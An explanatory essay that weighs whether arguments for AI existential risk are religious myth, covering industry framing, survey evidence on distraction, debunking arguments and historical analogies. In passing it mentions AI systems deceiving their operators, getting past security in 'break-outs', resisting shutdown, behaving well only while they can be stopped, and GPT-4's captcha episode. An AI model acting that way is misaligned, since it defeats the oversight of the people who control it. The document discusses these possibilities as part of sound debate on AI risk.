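1. Arguments for existential risk from AI offer no testable hypothesis.
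2. Claims like that are religious speculation, not science.
3. Extraordinary claims need extraordinary proof, and the destruction of humanity by AI is an extraordinary claim.
4. The arguments also contradict themselves, because they imagine an AI that is able to destroy the world but so limited that a bug or blind rule-following derails it.
5. They are therefore unfounded speculation.

This version does not use the claim that AI is not alive. Its weakest step is the supposed contradiction, which confuses what a system can do with what it aims at. A good fraudster understands exactly what clients want and takes their savings anyway. In the same way, the paperclip machine could know that its makers would be appalled and carry on anyway.

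The demand for a test is more serious. People can test the premises of the doom argument, though nobody would survive to report a test of its conclusion. On the same podcast, Yudkowsky said the critical moment comes when a system can deceive its operators or get past their security. People can look for this, and the break-outs of summer 2026 are evidence about part of it.

Andreessen's question is harder to answer if a dangerous AI would behave well for as long as people could stop it, because bad behaviour would then support the warning but good behaviour wouldn't refute it. The warning can still be tested on systems too weak to fake good behaviour. If they behaved well for years, under pressure and with tempting shortcuts available, everyone should be less worried. People who warn of doom would have a better answer to Andreessen if they specified in advance how much less.

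He does not hold his own forecasts to this standard. To argue that people worried about AI doom are a "millenarian apocalypse cult", he quotes Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism and inserts their beliefs in square brackets. Where the definition calls for a new, purified world, he inserts only "AI bans". His own essay fits that part of the definition better, since it looks forward to cures for all diseases, interstellar travel and a "material utopia".

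### A story that suits the industry

Ball blames the companies for setting the terms of the debate by exploiting a long tradition of tales about intelligent machines and a newer myth of brilliant men whose inventions are beyond everyone else. Talk of danger then flatters the inventors, since only a genius could make something so dangerous. He holds that the real counter-argument is about this framing, not "the numbers or probabilities".

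In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) responded to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, who had all just called for AI development to slow down. She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. Whatever the executives believe, she argued, their talk of extinction is "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms", and with it they ask the public to ignore "AI war machines".

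Adam Becker, the science writer whose book Farrell reviewed, extends the criticism to people with no company to promote. In an article for The Atlantic, which Johnson quotes, Becker argues that those who predict destruction by superintelligence "serve the same interests" as those who expect it to solve every problem. Even people who sincerely predict doom tell the public and investors that the technology is immensely powerful. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna put it more bluntly in *The AI Con*: "Scratch a Doomer and find a Booster."

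There is some evidence that making AI seem dangerous helps sell it. Quanta Magazine points out that OpenAI's account of the captcha test left out the prompts and human help GPT-4 received, which made the model look more cunning than it was. Amazon's Super Bowl ad for its Alexa+ assistant showed it killing the actor Chris Hemsworth in several ways. But Lennard acknowledges that AI stocks fell during the September alarm. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) points out that companies with dangerous products have usually played down the danger, as tobacco firms did. It adds that whistleblowers accused OpenAI in 2024 of using restrictive agreements to stop staff from alerting regulators to safety risks.

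The two camps also disagree about the effects of the fear. Andreessen compares some AI executives to the bootleggers who profited from Prohibition, because strict rules would protect them from smaller competitors. He expects the panic to produce too much regulation, while Lennard expects it to help companies avoid dealing with the harms that matter. Both could happen if lawmakers wrote strict rules about the wrong things, but a critic who claims this has happened needs evidence about what lawmakers did.

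### Does extinction crowd out everything else?

Cegłowski complained about misdirected attention in 2016, and *Nature* told people in a 2023 editorial to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of existential risk distract the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group read five news items about AI as an existential threat, another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

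The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines on average ratings. The P values are adjusted for the large number of hypotheses tested, and researchers conventionally count a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
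| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If the idea of extinction distracted people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. Only one rating fell, in the second study, and the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger third study did not reproduce this. Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing, and more likely to cause, immediate harms than existential ones.

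The survey does not show that the distraction claim is false. Participants read a handful of headlines, and nobody had to fill a front page, award a grant or fit hearings into a legislative session, where one subject is most likely to push out another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanize AI, likewise treats funding and regulatory attention as open questions. An enthusiastic reader of the paper therefore went too far in the LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, which says the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes announced the paper almost as flatly, and its title makes the same claim, but in a University of Zurich press release she said more carefully that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

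A little evidence suggests that attention to extinction has not drawn funding away from work on present harms. Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, note that funders kept supporting organisations concerned with AI ethics after extinction became news in 2023. In August 2023, for example, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. Its 2021 grant was $0.57 million over five years, so the yearly amount nearly quadrupled. But these are a few grants, and nobody knows how large they would have been if extinction had stayed out of the news.

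The record of governments is mixed. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills against deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. But Britain's AI Safety Summit concentrated on existential risk, a focus that Swoboda and colleagues defend as natural for an international meeting. These events happened well before Coxon resigned, so they cannot show whether Lennard was right about September 2026.

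Extinction may also be too remote a subject to hold the public's attention for long. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. This is a problem for campaigners who warn of extinction and for critics who think the Frankenstein story strongly influences the public.

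A warning can distract people and still be true, as it would be if a government used news of an approaching army to bury a scandal. The philosopher Huw Price, answering the *Nature* editorial in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), asks why people should not care about both kinds of risk. Someone who is sure that AI will never kill everyone can reply that time spent on extinction is taken from data centres and weapons, but someone who accepts Hubinger's 10% will think that time well spent. Whether extinction is a distraction therefore depends on how probable it is, although Ball wants to argue about the framing instead of the probabilities.

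## Whether a mythic or religious origin counts against the argument

Calling AI doom a myth or a religion bears on its probability if a belief's origin is evidence about whether the belief is true. Philosophy teachers usually warn students against assuming that it is, and call the mistake the genetic fallacy. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, explains the usual reason with an example. Whether a cat is on the mat depends entirely on the cat, so the belief that it is there can be true even if the believer got the idea from a blow to the head. Similarly, a researcher who took the whole idea of AI doom from *The Terminator* could still be right.

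Klement nevertheless thinks the textbook rule is too simple. Someone with good eyesight who looks at a nearby cat in daylight is almost always right about where it is, so learning that a belief was formed this way is excellent evidence for it. Origins work less well as evidence against a belief. A magic eight-ball, a toy that answers questions at random, gets about half of all yes-or-no questions right. Someone who relies on one has no good reason for their belief, but that doesn't make the belief probably false. To show from its origin that a belief is probably false, a critic must show that its source is "anti-reliable", meaning that it produces false beliefs much more often than true ones.

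Critics of AI doom can point to apocalyptic prophecy as an unreliable source, given its long record of failure, but they would have to show that the warning about AI comes from the same source. Klement's example is an astrologer who makes very detailed predictions about somebody's life. Such guesses are nearly always wrong because so many details have to come true together. This counts more against a scenario as detailed as *AI 2027* than against the general claim that people could lose control of AI.

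### Off-track beliefs

An origin can also undermine a belief without showing that it is false. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the example of someone who decides what to believe by flipping a coin. That person's belief is unjustified, because the coin has no connection with the truth. Kahane calls such a process "off track". Vanity and self-interest are off track too, and so is the devotion of a mother who would admire her son whatever he did. A debunking argument has two premises and a conclusion:

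1. A certain process explains why a person believes something (the causal premise).
2. That process is off track (the epistemic premise).
3. The person's belief is therefore unjustified.

The causal premise is harder to establish than it looks, because the off-track process has to explain the belief so fully that nothing that tracks the truth could also have sustained it. Kahane discusses a suggestion that Karl Marx owed his views on alienation to an agonizing skin disease that supposedly causes self-loathing. Even if the disease set Marx thinking, he may have found good reasons later, and those reasons may be what kept him convinced. Similarly, Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but that doesn't count against relativity.

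By that standard, a critic would have to show that science fiction still keeps Yudkowsky or Hubinger convinced, not just that it first interested them in AI. One way to find out is to ask what would change their minds. A researcher who would give the same estimate whether AI systems resisted shutdown or accepted it for years would be much like the doting mother. A researcher whose estimate would fall after years of AI systems accepting shutdown is responding to evidence, wherever the interest began.

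Kahane adds, in the critics' favor, that an influence that does not track the truth can also shape the reasons people find later, in which case they are only rationalizing. It is quite possible that a lifetime of robot films makes a weak step in Bostrom's argument feel obvious, but finding out whether a step is weak requires examining it.

A debunking argument also fails to discredit a claim that has other support. Many people probably fear AI because of films and have never read Bostrom. Their belief may well be unjustified, but anyone can still assess the four-step argument. Kahane distinguishes whether somebody's belief *is* justified from whether it *could* be, perhaps by reasons already available. Critics who conclude that the warning is baseless because many people got their fear from films are confusing these two questions.

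Debunking is most effective where people have run out of reasons and rely on intuition, which is why philosophers so often aim it at moral beliefs. Vavova, in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, sums up the challenge as the claim that people hold their values only because they evolved to. Most of the argument for AI doom doesn't rely on intuition in this way, since its premises are about how training works and what a system would need to reach its goals. The probabilities people give are more open to debunking. If Hubinger's unexplained 10% is partly a feeling about how the story ends, an account of where such feelings come from is a fair reason to trust the number less. The same applies to a sceptic who puts the chance near zero because AI doom sounds like a film.

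Klement notes that origins also matter when people argue from the existence of a belief to its truth, on the grounds that its truth best explains why anyone holds it. Much of the public reaction to Coxon took this form: if people inside the AI companies are frightened, they must have seen something. A critic can fairly respond with a different explanation for the fear, such as years spent among colleagues who read the same books and blogs. Klement points out that this is not a genetic fallacy, because the other side brought up the origin of the belief first. If the critic's explanation is better, the insiders' fear becomes weaker evidence, but this doesn't affect the quality of their arguments.

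### How much should a resemblance count?

A belief's resemblance to a religion might be a warning sign even when nobody knows what caused the belief, just as a spelling mistake in an email supposedly from a bank suggests fraud. The sign is weaker the more often sound arguments also resemble religions.

Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives the argument for AI doom a 10% chance of being sound, and that such an argument would resemble a religion 60% of the time if sound and 90% of the time if unsound. Out of 1,000 arguments like this one, 100 would be sound, and 60 of those would resemble a religion. Of the 900 unsound arguments, 810 would resemble one. So 60 of the 870 arguments that resemble a religion would be sound, and the resemblance lowers the chance that the argument for AI doom is sound from 10% to about 6.9%.

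The next table varies the assumption about sound arguments and keeps the rest.

| Sound arguments that resemble a religion | Unsound arguments that do | New chance that this one is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 10% |
| 60% | 90% | 6.9% |
| 30% | 90% | 3.6% |
| 8% | 90% | 1.0% |

Any true warning of extinction, such as one about an approaching asteroid, would sound apocalyptic because of its subject. To bring the estimate down to 1%, a critic has to hold that hardly any well-founded warning of extinction would sound religious, which is difficult to believe.

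Some features, such as a promise of immortality, are more informative because a true warning would not need them. If that promise accompanied 20% of sound arguments and 80% of unsound ones, the same calculation would lower the 10% to 2.7%. But the four-step argument does not include it. A critic can still make the more modest point that some proponents' hope of living forever is evidence about their judgement.

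People may also count the resemblance twice. Almost everyone in the debate had heard of *The Terminator* before estimating the chance of AI doom. Someone who arrived at 10% after allowing for how suspiciously familiar the story is should not lower the figure again when a critic points out the resemblance.

### Progress, apocalypse and extinction

Historians had a version of this dispute long before people worried about AI. In 1949 the German philosopher Karl Löwith argued that the modern idea of progress was Christian eschatology in secular form. He said people still believed that history had a goal, even though they had stopped expecting God to bring it about. Löwith concluded that progress was an illegitimate idea, because the modern age claimed to have broken with religious dogma but had borrowed its own central belief from that dogma.

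Hans Blumenberg, another German philosopher, disputed this account of the borrowing in 1964. He argued that while Christians waited for an apocalypse that kept failing to arrive, people began to see history as something they were making themselves through accumulating discoveries and inventions. The idea of progress, in his view, began as a reasonable summary of that experience. But Christianity had also taught people to expect an answer to where all of history was heading. When its answer lost credibility, people still expected one, and they stretched the modest idea of progress to provide it.

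In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, Moynihan applies Blumenberg's reply to the AI debate. Moynihan is a historian of ideas and a visiting researcher at a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, so he is not neutral, although he finds more religion in the field than most of its members would. He thinks the concept of human extinction is distinctly modern. An apocalypse completes the moral order of the universe, because the wicked get what they deserve and the righteous live on. Extinction ends that order permanently, because the people who cared about right and wrong disappear and the physical universe carries on with no tendency to bring their values back.

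If Moynihan is right, extinction is close to the opposite of what the prophets promised. The charge that AI doom is the Christian apocalypse with God left out then needs a lot of qualification, because without God there is also no judgment and no one is saved. But some people who talk about superintelligence are still open to the charge. The Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin came to believe that intelligence would perfect itself by leaving humanity behind, and he wrote of the "evacuation, pure and simple, of the old mankind". He saw the end of humanity as the completion of a cosmic order. Some of the technologists who now welcome digital successors agree, whether or not they share his theology.

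Moynihan concedes to the critics that people concerned with AI safety can inherit religious expectations without noticing, above all the hope that history will reach a final, perfect state. In the AI version of this hope, a superintelligence with the right goals settles every question and disagreement, and humanity then locks in the answers and spreads them through the universe. Moynihan doesn't expect history to end this way, because he thinks people will keep revising their values for as long as there are people. He suspects that he overreached in the same way at the end of his 2020 book on the history of extinction.

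This is a better criticism than the charge of retelling a myth, because it identifies a specific mistake people can look for. Anyone who expects paradise from a well-designed superintelligence has a reason to build one fast and to accept enormous risks in doing so. The inherited hope is therefore more likely to distort judgements about what to do than about whether AI is dangerous. If anything, it encourages the race that Coxon complained about.

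Moynihan also finds a theological inheritance in ideas about the danger itself. Late medieval theologians such as William of Ockham insisted that nothing limited God's power, and they worked through the alarming things he could choose to do. They distinguished what God does within the order he has established from the far wider range of what he could do, which Moynihan compares to the difference between an aligned and an unaligned superintelligence. The argument for AI doom requires a system that people cannot correct, but that system need not be close to omnipotent. Writers who go from "much more capable than people" to "able to do anything" have assumed part of what they need to show, and centuries of thinking about God may make that step feel natural.

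### Setting fire to the sky

During the Second World War, physicists worried about a more literal apocalypse. An atomic bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. The fusion would release more heat, and the reaction might spread until it had burned the whole atmosphere. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the reaction of Arthur Compton, a physicist who helped lead the American bomb project: "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the end of mankind.

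The fear that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere was a story about stolen fire, with scientists in the role of Prometheus. Physicists settled the question by calculation, not by pointing out the resemblance to the myth. They compared the energy the reaction would produce with the energy the hot gas would lose as radiation. They found that the losses would be greater at any temperature, so a reaction that started would die out. Three Manhattan Project scientists set out the calculations in a 1946 report.

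The check was very good but not perfect. According to *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the report left open a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, and it called for further work because its reasoning lacked a satisfactory basis in experiment. That caution was sensible. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute almost nothing.

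People have also put the risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million, although *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* casts doubt on whether any meaningful calculation could have produced that figure. Hubinger's 10% is more than 30,000 times as high, which still gives some idea of scale.

AI does not yet allow a comparable check. The physicists had well-tested laws and could reduce the question to whether one quantity was larger than another at every temperature, including temperatures no bomb had reached. Nobody has a law that predicts which goals a training method will produce, or a quantity that must stay below some limit for people to keep control. Engineers can test a finished system, and tests have already revealed behaviour that its makers did not intend. But testing a weaker system, like setting off a small bomb, gives evidence about that system and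 leaves open what a much more powerful one would do.

Critics can fairly count the fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere among the apocalyptic warnings that proved false. But specialists took that warning seriously, worked out what it would require, and showed that those conditions did not hold. There is no similar result for AI, which does not make the warning about AI true but does mean that confident reassurance is not backed by a calculation either.

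### The optimists' ancestors

Kahane observes that debunking can apply to both sides of a dispute, and it is easy to apply to optimists about AI. Moynihan compares some of them to the Brethren of the Free Spirit, medieval radicals who thought they could become divine by abandoning moral restraint. He calls the Brethren the "spiritual accelerationists of their day", a reference to people who now want AI to be developed as fast as possible. Many optimists also have a financial interest, the standard example of an influence on belief that is unrelated to the truth. An investor who could make billions from AI has at least as much reason to think it safe as a science fiction reader has to find it frightening.

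None of this shows that the optimists are wrong. Pointing to Andreessen's money does not answer his arguments, just as pointing to Yudkowsky's reading does not answer the case for doom. Critics who use one kind of debunking and object to the other are being inconsistent, whether or not they worry about AI.

Kahane also points out that debunking only removes the justification for a belief. Showing that nobody is justified in believing that AI will kill everyone would not justify believing that it won't. Discrediting both camps would leave people uncertain about extinction, which is not very reassuring.

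### A scholar of religion and a bishop

Beth Singler, who studies digital religion at the University of Zurich, and Steven Croft, until recently the Church of England's Bishop of Oxford, took up the question in September 2026. They were the main speakers in an online debate that the Religion Media Centre, a British organisation, held soon after Coxon's resignation. Bowring (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Human Future*, introduced the debate with the warnings that AI could kill off humanity within the decade through viruses or collapsing infrastructure.

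The Korea Daily's *AI Doomsday* (2026) reports that Singler compared the technological singularity with the Rapture and found a traditional pattern in talk of AI, in which a new world rises after the old one is destroyed. That pattern fits Teilhard's intellectual successors much better than Bostrom's paperclip machine. Singler's main interest, though, was why people keep describing the future of AI as either salvation or annihilation. She said the issue was how people explain the risks of AI, not whether it is dangerous.

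Her view therefore offers little support to critics who want to dismiss the warning. In an interview with Brickell, in *Why AI Can't Escape Religion*, she said that "religion" should not be "a dirty word", and that among religious and cultural ideas "nothing emerges from nothing". If every idea comes from older ones, then having older sources can't be what separates false ideas from true ones.

Croft argued that people should not dismiss the risks of AI as science fiction, whatever religious language surrounds them. According to The Korea Daily, he drew on his time in the House of Lords, where he had watched political leaders fail to take warnings about AI seriously for a decade while AI spread into warfare, healthcare and education. These are mostly present harms, and they do not make extinction more likely. Croft also uses "existential" broadly. In his last speech to the Lords, reproduced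 in the Diocese of Oxford's *Bishop's last speech in House of Lords*, he applied it to risks to mental health, the climate, truth and patterns of work. But he also said that every scenario exercise he had read identified growing existential risk, and that commercial pressure was behind almost all of the acceleration in AI. He asked ministers what they were doing to show that Britain was willing to slow development "to a manageable pace", and to bring other countries with it.
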